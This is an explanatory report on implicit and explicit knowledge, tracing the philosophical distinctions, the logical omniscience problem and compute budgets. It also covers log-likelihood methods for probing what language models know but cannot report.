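# Implicit and explicit knowledge in learned systems: how knowledge is made explicit, and what language models know and can report

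## The meanings of "implicit" and "explicit" knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that its holder can put into words, such as the date of a battle or the rule for converting miles to kilometres. Implicit knowledge, which many authors also call tacit knowledge, shows in what someone does even though they do not or cannot state it. The usual example is a native speaker's grasp of grammar. Philosophers and psychologists drew this distinction for people, and researchers now apply it to computer systems that learn from data, especially large language models. These models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may contain information that never appears in their answers. The terms are awkward to apply to such systems, in part because "implicit" already had several meanings when it was applied only to people.

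The philosophers Michael Dummett and Daniel Dennett used "explicit" and "implicit" differently. In *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics* (1991), Dummett held that knowledge is explicit if suitable enquiry or prompting can elicit a statement of it. A person who knows elementary arithmetic but has never added 68 and 57 will say "125" a few seconds after being asked for the sum, so on Dummett's definition she knows it explicitly even before she works it out. In his essay *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983), Dennett called information implicit in a system when it follows logically from something that the system stores explicitly. On his definition she knows the sum only implicitly before she does the calculation, because it follows from the single-digit sums and the carrying procedure in her memory but is not itself stored there.

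The two philosophers agree about every fact of the case, but Dummett's test concerns what questioning can bring out of her, while Dennett's concerns what she has stored. This difference matters when someone claims that a language model "implicitly knows" a theorem. The claim could mean that the theorem follows from axioms the model has learned, which is trivial because every theorem of a theory follows from its axioms. It could also mean that the model has stored the theorem but doesn't state it in its answers. Evidence that the theorem follows from the learned axioms is not evidence that the model has stored it.

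### Statable, stored, written down

The oldest of the modern distinctions is between what people can and cannot say. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognise a face among thousands but cannot say how. In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi worked out the rule that cyclists follow to stay upright: for a given angle of imbalance, they steer into a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclists can state this rule, and someone who can state it may still be unable to ride.

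How much knowledge counts as implicit depends on what counts as suitable prompting. Some people can recall a telephone number only with a keypad to press, and a dancer may have to show a step before she can describe it. If an interviewer allows only words, in a bare room, much of the knowledge that a better interview would have brought out will look implicit. Famous cases of expertise call for the same caution. Many of the workers who sort day-old chicks by sex learned the job with the help of diagrams, although writers on tacit knowledge often cite them as people who have no idea how they do it. Drayson, in *The psychology of implicit knowledge*, sets a stricter standard for explicit knowledge by requiring conscious access as well as statability, so a person must be able to introspect what she knows as well as articulate it. These two abilities usually go together in people but may not in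 machines.

Whether a system can state a piece of information is a separate question from whether it stores that information or only things that imply it. People can state the sum of 68 and 57 without having stored it, because they can work it out from what they have stored. People can also store information that affects what they do but that they cannot report in answer to ordinary questions. In a standard memory experiment, psychologists ask people to put a list of words into alphabetical order and say nothing about remembering them. Later they flash strings of letters on a screen for about 50 milliseconds each and ask whether each string is a real word. Some strings are words from the list, some are new words, and some are non-words such as "bluck". People correctly recognise the words from the list more often than the new ones, so they have retained something about the list. This advantage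 shrinks a great deal if the typeface or size changes, which suggests that they have stored how the words looked. Patients with amnesia show effects of this kind for words that they cannot recall having seen.

Blindsight is the closest counterpart in perception. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when pressed to guess, they can often tell whether something is there. They fail to report what is in front of them at that moment, and the failure has nothing to do with memory.

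Rules can also be explicit or implicit. One adding machine might carry digits by executing the lines of a program, while another uses gears, with each wheel pushing the next forward by one tooth when it completes a turn. Both add correctly, but only the first contains a written rule. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which argues against neural networks as models of the mind, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that even an ordinary digital computer needs explicit symbols only for its data, because its rules may be wired into the machine. The absence of written rules is therefore a poor reason to classify a system as either a neural network or a symbolic system.

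A programmer once complained to Dennett that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful and correctly predicted the program's play, but no line of the program mentioned getting the queen out early. The tendency came from many other instructions working together, and nobody had deliberately programmed it.

A system can also contain a written rule without being able to state it. A payroll program, for example, contains the tax rules in plain code but cannot report them. People can also follow a pattern without being able to state a rule for it. In experiments by the psychologist Arthur Reber, volunteers learned to sort strings of letters by whether they followed an artificial grammar, and some sorted consistently without being able to report any rule. It is hard to tell from their answers whether they had absorbed a rule or only remembered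 strings that looked similar.

Because usage varies so much, this report uses *explicit knowledge* in Dummett's sense, to mean knowledge that a system can state when suitably asked. *Implicit knowledge* is information that a system holds in some form but does not, or cannot, state when asked. *Implied content*, which Dennett calls "implicit", is whatever follows logically from what a system has stored, whether or not it has drawn the conclusion. A *tacit rule* is a rule that nobody wrote into the system and that the system may be unable to state, but that is a common cause of many of its responses.

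In these terms, the sum of 68 and 57 is at first implied content, which our arithmetician can work out and state when asked. Whether she already knows it explicitly depends on how much calculation we allow between the question and the answer. If we set no limit, anyone who knew a few axioms would know every theorem that follows from them, a problem logicians call logical omniscience.

### How a language model works

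A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. It works on tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. The vocabulary of tokens is fixed and usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The program converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with another set of numbers, the *weights*, and mixes in information from earlier tokens.

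Large models have billions of weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model answers. The *activations* are the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input. A question about Paris and a question about Oslo use the same weights but produce different activations. Any information the model has about Norway while it is answering a question about France can only be in the weights.

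After its last layer, the network produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Given "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives nearly all of the probability to "Paris". The program then either draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling, or takes the most probable one. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

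A single reply is therefore weak evidence of whether a model knows something. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 0.3 and a particular wrong answer 0.4. Under plain sampling, the correct answer will appear about three times in ten. If the program always takes the most probable token, the correct answer will never appear. Yet the model has some information about the answer, because it ranks the correct one far above thousands of alternatives.

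Researchers can also read the probabilities directly. To find the probability of a whole sentence, they multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Because such products quickly become tiny, they usually work with the logarithm, which turns the multiplication into a sum:

log P(x₁, …, xₙ) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This quantity is the *log-likelihood* of the text. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.4 and a log-likelihood of about −0.92 in natural logarithms. A researcher can compare the log-likelihoods of a true sentence and a false one to learn which the model assigns a higher probability, without having it write either. Sentence length and word frequency also affect log-likelihood, so the comparison should account for them.

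Training starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on a passage of text, compares the predicted probabilities with the actual next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Nobody enters the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" into a register of facts. The model comes to produce the sentence because doing so helps it predict text, and the information may be spread over many weights, each of which also serves other purposes. Dennett's definition presupposes a stock of explicitly stored items from which other things follow. A person's notebook and the text in a model's input both provide such a stock, but it is much less clear that the weights do.

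*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. It can change what a model will state without removing the underlying information, so a refusal or a bland answer does not show that the model lacks that information. Experimenters also use it to give a model a new fact or habit and then check whether the model can report it.

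Most current models can also write a *chain of thought*, intermediate text before the final answer, which gives them more computation. The model produces each token with one pass through a fixed number of layers, so if it has to give the product of two six-digit numbers at once, it must do the work in very few passes. If it writes out partial products first, it can use them as input in later passes, much as a person with pencil and paper need not keep the carried digits in her head. The same weights can therefore fail a question in one format and answer it correctly in another, so Dummett's phrase "suitable prompting" has to include the choice of format.

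### Whether models know anything

Many philosophers would object to the word "know" in the preceding paragraphs. On the traditional account, knowledge requires at least a justified, true belief. A network that assigns probabilities to tokens may not have beliefs at all. It was also trained to predict what people write, which includes falsehoods. And a model may affirm a claim under one wording and deny it under another. If a person did this, we would take it as a sign that she had no settled view.

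In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked what it would take for OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to know that the Earth is round. They adapted five definitions from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge, to language models. One defines knowledge as true belief, and another adds justification. A third treats knowledge as a basic state that cannot be broken down into belief plus other conditions. A fourth ties knowledge to intellectual virtue, and a fifth to successful prediction.

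Whether a model counts as knowing something depends heavily on which account of knowledge we choose. If knowing that the Earth is round means predicting correctly in situations where its shape matters, then a model that reliably answers questions about horizons, time zones and flight paths has a strong claim to know it. If knowledge requires justification, we have to decide whether it is enough that the model can produce good reasons on request, or whether those reasons must have helped it reach the answer. On the virtue account, we have to ask whether the correct answer came from the model's own competence or from that of the people who wrote the training text.

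Fierro and colleagues also surveyed about a hundred professional philosophers and computer scientists, asking which definitions of knowledge they preferred and whether language models know anything now or could in theory. Asking both questions can show where the disagreement lies, because two respondents who give opposite answers about GPT-4 may agree completely about what it can do and differ only over the definition of knowledge. Neither a survey nor an experiment on the model can settle that difference. Fierro and colleagues found that research on language models uses the word "knowledge" inconsistently, and they proposed separate tests for the different definitions.

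Another approach is to grant that models have a kind of knowledge and then ask how closely it resembles ours. In *From Task Structures to World Models* (2024), the philosopher L. A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim credit language models with *instrumental knowledge*, which a model gains by using next-word generation as an instrument. They contrast it with the *worldly knowledge* that people ordinarily have. Cognitive scientists usually explain worldly knowledge by proposing that people carry structured models of the world, containing objects, causes and places. Researchers can then use experiments to study how much of that structure a language model acquires in learning to predict words.

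Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. Davies defined tacit knowledge in terms of the causes behind a system's responses, and he denied that neural networks could have it. Budding's argument is attractive because the definition doesn't mention consciousness or the ability to put knowledge into words, so the dispute is about how a network is organised inside. For the same reason, a model could satisfy Davies's definition and still fail to meet most of the five definitions that Fierro and colleagues considered.

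In this report, a model knows something if its weights or activations carry correct information that systematically affects its output over a range of inputs. This excludes a single lucky answer, as well as information that a researcher can find in the network but that has no effect on what the model does. If the information is false, it is called "information" rather than "knowledge". Saying that a model knows something does not imply that it is conscious, that it believes anything or that it could justify its answer. For models, explicit knowledge therefore does not require conscious access, as it does for Drayson. It requires only that the model state the information when suitably asked, which an experimenter can check.

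## Deciding how much reasoning may count as already knowing

Anyone who applies Dummett's definition has to set a *compute budget*, a limit on how much calculation can come between a question and its answer for the answer to count as already known. Logicians found the same need through the problem of logical omniscience. Their laws for the word "knows" seemed reasonable, but fitted only people who had already finished all possible reasoning.

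### How the standard logic produces omniscience

The standard treatment goes back to *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who started from the idea that information rules out possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. The yard may contain a hen, a dog, both or neither. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. When Zoe hears clucking, two possibilities remain, a hen with a dog and a hen without one. Both include a hen but only one includes a dog, so she knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

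Logicians call each complete possibility a *possible world*. Let W′ be the set of worlds that a person considers possible, and let Kφ abbreviate "she knows that φ". The definition is then:

Kφ is true if and only if φ is true in every world in W′.

Omniscience follows in a few lines.

1. Suppose that she knows φ and also knows that φ implies ψ.
2. By the definition, φ and "φ implies ψ" are both true in every world in W′.
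3. No world can make both of them true and ψ false, so ψ is true in every world in W′.
4. By the definition again, she knows ψ.

Let φ be all the axioms that some proof uses, joined by "and", and let ψ be the theorem it proves. "φ implies ψ" is a truth of logic, so it holds in every world and she knows it without doing any work. So if she knows the axioms, she also knows the theorem, however long the proof is.

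Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, calls it absurd that someone who knows the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, should know all their theorems. He connects the problem with Plato's *Meno*. If a conclusion is already implicit in the premises, it is hard to see how anyone learns anything from deduction, and Socrates answers that nobody does. The problem extends well beyond mathematics. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, observes that he can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, point out that the problem also has practical consequences. Much of cryptography relies on an eavesdropper being unable to factor a large number in any reasonable time. A logically omniscient eavesdropper would know the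 factors as soon as she saw the number, so the standard logic of knowledge is useless for asking whether a message is safe from a real eavesdropper.

### Repairs to the logic

The computer scientist Hector Levesque gave implicit and explicit belief separate operators in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984). He replaced possible worlds with *situations*, which may support a sentence's truth, its falsity, both or neither. In his logic, someone explicitly believes φ if every situation she considers supports the truth of φ. She implicitly believes φ if φ is true in every ordinary world compatible with those situations. Her implicit beliefs include every logical consequence of what she believes, but her explicit beliefs need not. Suppose one of her situations supports both p and not-p. It then supports "if p then q", which here means "not-p or q", even if it contains nothing about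 q. So she can explicitly believe p and "if p then q" without explicitly believing q.

This blocks omniscience, but whether Levesque's believer makes an inference has little to do with how difficult it is. She can miss a one-step inference that a child would make, yet she explicitly believes everything that follows from her explicit beliefs in a weaker logic, however long the derivation. For example, if she believes "p, and either q or r", she automatically believes "either p and q, or p and r", and the same holds for formulas too long for anyone to read.

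Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a different repair in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1988). They kept ordinary worlds and added a list of the sentences that a person is aware of. She implicitly believes φ if φ is true in every world she considers possible, and explicitly believes it if φ is also on the list. This approach suits cases where someone lacks a concept altogether. Halpern and Pucella's example is someone weighing an attack on Iraq who cannot contemplate some of the outcomes, and so can neither believe nor doubt that they will happen.

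Defining explicit belief by awareness works much less well for mathematics. Suppose someone accepts the axioms of arithmetic and is trying to find out whether a statement follows from them. To work on the statement, she must be aware of it. If it does follow, she implicitly believes it, so by the definition she already explicitly believes it. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, objects that this rules out research, since a researcher has to be both aware of a problem and unsure of its answer. He also notes that much of the omniscience returns if we make the natural assumption that anyone aware of a sentence is aware of its parts. Someone who explicitly believes φ and "φ implies ψ" is then aware of ψ, which follows from what she believes, so she explicitly believes ψ too and can never fail to draw the conclusion.

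In 1994 Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi built computation into the definition of knowledge. In their account of *algorithmic knowledge*, each agent has a procedure A that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent knows φ if and only if A(φ) = "Yes". Halpern and Pucella apply this to a standard model of an eavesdropper on a network. Her procedure counts her as having any message she has intercepted, either half of any joined pair she has, and the contents of any encrypted message she has if she also has its key. Without the key, the procedure cannot find the contents, so the analyst can say exactly what she knows.

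The definition needs a restriction, because an agent whose procedure returned "Yes" to everything would count as knowing everything, including falsehoods. Halpern and Pucella call a procedure *sound* if it returns "Yes" only for sentences that are true in every world the agent considers possible and "No" only for sentences that are false in at least one of them. Even a sound procedure is useful only to someone who can say what it is. Suppose Alice wants to estimate the chance that Eve has decrypted a message but doesn't know what method Eve uses. Halpern and Pucella recommend awareness for this case, since Alice can assign probabilities to whether Eve has the contents without describing how Eve got them. The definition also has no time limit, so a procedure that returns "Yes" after a century counts as much as one that returns it immediately.

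The comparison showed a more general weakness. If an agent is allowed to consider no ordinary world possible, each of these approaches can represent any finite list of sentences as exactly what the agent knows. The formalism alone therefore excludes no such list. All the content comes from the list of sentences or the procedure that the modeller supplies, and she has to explain where she got it.

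Awareness models have trouble representing some doubts once probability is added. Suppose Alice thinks a large number has a one in three chance of being prime. In an awareness model, the number is prime in every world or in none, so its probability of being prime is 1 or 0. The model can represent her doubt only as a lack of awareness, although she is thinking about the question. Halpern and Pucella prefer to use *impossible worlds*, in which mathematical falsehoods may hold. If Alice cares whether each of k numbers is prime, they set up 2ᵏ worlds, one for each combination of prime and composite. Only one of these worlds is possible, and she cannot yet tell which. A test then removes the worlds she can recognise as impossible. A simple test would establish that 3 is prime but could not settle whether 2^24,036,583 − 1 is, and a test with more resources would remove more worlds. This comes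 close to including a compute budget in the logic, although the modeller still has to choose the test.

### Storage and availability

In two papers called *The Problem of Logical Omniscience* (1991 and 1999), the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued that what matters is which information is available for use. He was rejecting a simpler view, which treats beliefs as stored sentences and says that the axioms are stored but the theorem is not. Finding a stored sentence takes computation, just as deduction does. A sentence that is never retrieved has no effect on what a person does, while a sum she has never stored but can work out instantly may guide her as well as any memory.

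Stored information can be slow to find. A printed telephone directory contains the name of the person whose number is 555 0142, but a reader who has only the number may have to go through every page to find it. Memory can work the same way. Aaronson remarks that most people have probably come across the fact that 91 is composite, yet may still need a moment to recall it. They have probably never come across the fact that 83,190 is composite, but they agree as soon as someone asks.

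Stalnaker pointed out that whether information is available to someone depends on the question she is asked. She may see quickly that 43 × 37 = 1591, because it equals (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9, but be stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1591. The two answers carry the same information, so we have to specify the question before we can say whether that information is available to her. Stalnaker regarded this dependence as a problem, since he wanted an account of what people know even when nobody is questioning them. He also suggested that people keep their beliefs in separate compartments, so that information available for one purpose may be unavailable for another, and that deduction partly consists in bringing the compartments together.

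Defenders of storage reply that without a store, it is unclear what implicit beliefs follow from. Giordani defines a person's explicit beliefs as the sentences in a database, and her implicit beliefs as whatever is true in every world where all those sentences are true. He shows that an awareness model lacks this connection between explicit and implicit belief. For any elementary sentence that a person is unaware of, one can construct a model in which she implicitly believes it, whatever she explicitly believes.

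He also gives the example of the logician Gottlob Frege, who believed a principle called Law V until Bertrand Russell showed that it led to a contradiction. If an awareness model requires consistent beliefs, it implies that Frege never explicitly believed Law V, but if it allows inconsistent ones, it implies that he explicitly believed every contradiction he was aware of. A database allows the natural description, in which Frege's database contained Law V but not the contradiction that followed from it.

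This is a good argument for keeping a separate term for implied content, but a weaker one for thinking that a list can explain what people know. Aaronson objects that listing the sentences a person knows doesn't explain how or why she knows them. Stalnaker's point about retrieval also stands, because checking whether a sentence is in Giordani's database takes no effort. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would drop the assumption that people have instant access to all their information, without supposing that they store it as sentences. He is not sure this is possible, because the limits on access may depend on details of the brain that have no simple description at the level of beliefs. People may also have good reason not to store much of what they could, and Gilbert Harman advised against cluttering the mind with trivial consequences. Asking what a store contains makes sense when an investigator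 can read it, as with a notebook. When nobody can read the contents directly, she has to test whether information is available, which means setting a limit on how much reasoning to allow.

### The largest known prime

Mathematicians already use the word "known" with an unstated limit on how much reasoning it allows. A Mersenne prime is a prime of the form 2ᵏ − 1. In October 2024, Luke Durant, a volunteer in the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), found a new largest known prime, p = 2^136,279,841 − 1. It has 41,024,320 decimal digits (GIMPS, 2024), and the GIMPS home page still listed it as the record in February 2026.

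When Aaronson wrote, the largest known prime was p = 2^43,112,609 − 1, and he asked what makes such a prime "known". We don't have to be able to print its digits, because 2^(2^1000) is obviously a known power of 2 although nobody could ever write it out. An expression that picks out exactly one number, together with a proof that the number is prime, is not enough. If it were, anyone could break the record by defining p′ as the first prime larger than p, which is unique and prime by definition, but nobody would accept p′ as a known prime. A program could even find p′ in a finite time that we can bound in advance, since a theorem of Chebyshev guarantees a prime between any whole number above 1 and its double.

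Aaronson's explanation is that we have an efficient procedure for p but not for p′. Computer scientists usually call a procedure efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. In binary, 2ᵏ − 1 is a row of k ones, so given k, we can write it out in a number of steps proportional to k. Nobody has a procedure for finding the first prime after 2ᵏ − 1 that is proven to be comparably fast.

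The obvious way to find p′, the first prime after p, is to test the odd numbers after p one by one. Near p, roughly one whole number in 94 million is prime, so a searcher should expect to test tens of millions of numbers, each with over 41 million digits. The worst case depends on how large the gaps between primes can be. A conjecture by the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér implies that the gap between neighbouring n-digit primes never exceeds about n². If someone proved it, the one-by-one search would be provably efficient, and p′ would count as known on Aaronson's criterion even if nobody had computed any of its digits. At present, even assuming the unproved Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians can only limit the gap to about n × 2^(n/2), which is exponential.

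The same idea explains the two questions about 1591. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, while the steps needed by the fastest known factoring method for ordinary computers grow faster than any fixed power of n. Someone can therefore know how to check a product without knowing how to find its factors. Aaronson suggests treating much of our knowledge as *knowing how* to answer a whole family of questions in reasonable time, just as knowing Spanish means being able to understand and produce any number of sentences.

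Defined this way, knowledge can include its own consequences without becoming omniscience. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed a few basic functions, including addition and multiplication, and rules for building new functions from old ones. The functions that can be built this way are exactly the efficiently computable ones. Someone who "knew how" to compute all of them could do an enormous range of things but still could not compute functions that have no efficient procedure.

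Aaronson discusses several objections and does not claim to have solved the problem. One objection is that an agent credited with every efficient procedure would have no new ones to learn. He answers that she may have a procedure without recognising what it computes, which leaves knowledge of procedures still to be explained. It is also unclear which family a question belongs to. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard as an instance of "Is this large number composite?" and trivial as an instance of "Is this large number ending in 0 composite?" A person knows the answer quickly only if she notices the last digit. Growth rates describe how a procedure scales, so strictly speaking they imply nothing about a single case. Computing perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take about 10^60 steps, which is a fixed number and so counts as efficient under the definition. Anyone making a claim about a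 single question therefore has to state a limit in actual steps or time.

### What a Go program knows before it searches

Programs that play the board game Go illustrate the choice of budget. AlphaZero, developed by the AI company DeepMind, contains a neural network that takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before it moves, the program usually uses these outputs to search through likely continuations. Search made AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, much stronger. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) reports an Elo rating of 3,055 for the network alone and 5,185 for the full program. A gap of 200 Elo points means that the stronger player wins about three games in four.

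Suppose a Go program's network ranks a move fifth, and the search then finds that it is the best. An online discussion took up the question of whether the program knew the move beforehand. The discussion began with a proposal that people should try to learn everything a strong Go program knows. One critic replied that if the program may do more computation, it need not know anything at the start. The critic suggested that the best Go program might simply be an instruction to train something like AlphaZero for a million years and then play. A human player would know more about Go than this program at the start and less at the end. The proposer answered that the program knows different things at different times, so one should ask what it knows at a particular point in the computation.

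Much of this disagreement disappears once the budget is explicit. The program knows the move if the budget includes its usual search, but not if the budget is one pass through the network. The million-year program is a harder case because training changes the weights. It is clearest to say that training produces a new system, which may know a great deal, and that the training program knew little of it. Someone could treat the two as a single system, but every claim about what it knows would then need a budget of a million years. Such a claim would be barely stronger than saying that the rules of Go determine the best move.

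The participants also disagreed about whether the training program knows the rules. It contains a simulator that plays out games and determines the winner, so the rules are easy to extract from it. One participant denied that this was knowledge because the simulator was too simple and inflexible, and compared it with a sorting program, which we can describe without saying that it knows how to sort. This disagreement is about what kinds of system can know things. A reasoning budget can't settle it, because both sides agree that the simulator gives the right result immediately. Under this report's definition, the rules do count as knowledge, because they are correct information that affects the program's output across all its games.

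A claim that a system knows something should name the question, the procedure and the budget. "She knows the factors of 1591" is too vague to test. "Asked for the prime factors of 1591, she can find them by trial division with pencil and paper in five minutes" can be tested, and is probably true of most people who remember long division, since they need to try only the twelve primes from 2 to 37. It can be true even if she cannot give the factors from memory in two seconds. Definitions written for language models, the subject of the next section, fix some of these choices in advance. Investigators should also set the budget before they see the answers, because if they extend it after every failure, they can eventually credit the system with anything that its information implies and its procedure can reach.

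## Defining the two kinds of knowledge for a language model

Someone can get information out of a language model by asking it a question and reading the reply, or by using a program to feed it a text and read the probability it gives to each token. Hongler and Emil (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, based their definitions of explicit and implicit knowledge on this difference. They define a model's explicit knowledge as the questions it answers correctly with reasonably high probability when someone samples replies from it. If people ask a chatbot many times how many legs an ant has, the wording will vary but most replies will contain the number 6, so the model knows this explicitly. They define its implicit knowledge as everything an algorithm could compute from the probabilities the model assigns to texts.

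The first definition is close to Dummett's but adds a required success rate. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.3 doesn't know it explicitly, even though it will sometimes state it. The second definition covers far more than information that a system holds but does not state. It includes all of the model's explicit knowledge, because sampling a reply is an algorithm that uses the probabilities. It also includes many of the consequences of what the model has learned that nobody has yet worked out, which Dennett called implicit.

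*Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) keeps both definitions but requires the answer to come within a fixed computation budget. Its authors also point out that explicit knowledge depends on more than what a model learned from its training text. Without fine-tuning, a model may respond to the question about ants with four more quiz questions, since that is a likely continuation. A fine-tuned model may refuse a question that its earlier version would have answered. The reply also depends on how the program running the model chooses tokens. In each case, a program can still compute the probability the model assigns to a given answer. Fine-tuning changes these probabilities, however, so the versions before and after it count as two models with separate implicit knowledge.

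### The log-likelihood of a text

The simplest item of implicit knowledge on these definitions is the log-likelihood of a text. If the text follows a context c, such as a question, every probability in the sum also depends on c:

log P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = log P(x₁ | c) + log P(x₂ | c, x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A program computes it by giving the network the context and the text together. The network predicts the next token at every position of the input at the same time, so one pass produces every term of the sum (*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, 2024).

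Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, each given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole text is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, and its log-likelihood is about −6.9. One pass through the model gives this value exactly. Someone who can only sample replies will see the text about once in 1,000 tries, and has a 37 per cent chance of not seeing it in the first 1,000. Estimating its probability to within about 10 per cent would take around 100,000 samples. A thirty-token text in which these three probabilities repeat ten times would appear about once in 10^30 tries, but a program could still compute its log-likelihood, about −69, in a single pass.

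Hongler and colleagues use this argument to conclude that a model's implicit knowledge is strictly larger than its explicit knowledge. The argument shows that nobody can recover the log-likelihood of a long text by counting replies, but a model might still be able to state the number when asked, just as it can state how many legs an ant has. Only experiments can settle whether models can do this, and most seem unable to. Hongler and Emil observe that a model may understand what its loss on the sentence "what is your name" means (the loss is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed) and still be unable to give the figure.

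Ordinary training gives a model little opportunity to learn its own probabilities, because the training text doesn't contain them and they shift with every update to the weights. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) makes the more general point that nothing in training selects for accurate self-models. When a model writes a reply, the program adds each chosen token to the text without its probability. Some information about these probabilities does remain in the activations. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple regression on the activations can recover a substantial part of a text's average log-likelihood per token.

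The clearest evidence that models do not report their own probabilities comes from tests of grammar. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models on pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they computed the difference between the sentences' log-likelihoods and separately asked the model to judge the sentences. Both methods usually favoured the grammatical sentence, but they often disagreed about which pairs were the exceptions. Agreement between the methods was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers also matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random start. Song and colleagues suggest that models may use different knowledge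 to answer questions about grammar than to generate sentences.

Other kinds of self-prediction may be easier. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict features of their own replies, such as the fifth word, without a chain of thought. The models predicted these features somewhat better than other models did (p = 0.021). Unlike Song and colleagues, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues did not control for how similar the models were, and predicting a word is a different task from reporting a log-likelihood.

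Training can also give a model some of the missing ability. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained open models on questions about their own processing, such as what probability they had assigned to the token that came after "cat" in an earlier message. He reports that models can learn to state several internal quantities, including how spread out their predictions were at a given token. A model's probabilities can therefore be part of its explicit knowledge, but most current models cannot report them because nobody has trained them to.

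People outside the company that runs a model may be unable to read the probabilities either. When *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) appeared, OpenAI and DeepSeek gave users the probabilities of only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. So an outside tester could not compute the log-likelihood of a text containing a token outside those 20, although the company could.

### Reading a judgement from the probabilities

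Hongler and colleagues describe several ways to use log-likelihoods to find out things a model might not state. One estimates whether the model treats a statement as true.

1. Put the statement after the words "The following statement is true:" and compute its log-likelihood.
2. Put the same statement after "The following statement is false:" and compute its log-likelihood again.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first.
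4. Repeat with paraphrases of the prefixes and of the statement, and average the differences.

For a statement s, the difference in step 3 is:

Δ(s) = log P(s | "The following statement is true:") − log P(s | "The following statement is false:")

A positive result counts as "true". To use invented figures, if a statement has a log-likelihood of −21.4 after the first prefix and −23.7 after the second, the difference is 2.3, so the model assigns it about ten times the probability after "true". Since the statement is the same in both cases, the effects of its length and any rare words mostly cancel out.

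This measures how well each label predicts the statement, which can differ from whether the statement is true. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training calibrates a model on whether a given token comes next, which entails nothing about whether an assertion is true. If enough people present a falsehood as true, a model that predicts text well will present it as true too.

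In their earlier paper, Hongler and Emil reversed the order by having a program present the statement, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities of the tokens "true" and "false". Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested a version of this on five small open models with at most 8 billion weights. After each model answered a multiple-choice question, a program prompted it to judge its answer and recorded the probability of "True". Phalod compared this probability with a simpler confidence score based on the answer's average log-likelihood per token. He measured how often each score ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

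On difficult school science questions, the true/false prompt raised a 7-billion-weight model's score from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the same model improved only from 0.593 to 0.667, and the smallest model fell from 0.562 to 0.363, which is worse than chance. Rewording the prompt changed another model's score from 0.548 to 0.620. These models are small, and larger ones may do better, but the method was least reliable on common misconceptions, where someone checking a model's knowledge would most need it.

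A second procedure measures how much a hint helps. Let q be a problem, x a correct solution and h the hint. A program computes the log-likelihood of the solution after the problem alone, computes it again after the problem and the hint, and subtracts:

Δ(h) = log P(x | q, h) − log P(x | q)

Hongler and colleagues describe this as the amount by which the hint reduces the model's *surprise* at the solution, meaning the solution's negative log-likelihood. For example, the problem might be to find the prime factors of 1591, with "37 and 43" as the solution and "1591 = 1600 − 9" as the hint. If, again with invented figures, the model gives the solution a probability of 0.0001 without the hint and 0.1 with it, the log-likelihood rises from about −9.2 to −2.3, so the hint reduces the surprise by 6.9. The solution is now a thousand times as probable, but it would still appear in only one reply in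 ten, so someone who read only a few replies might conclude that the hint had no effect.

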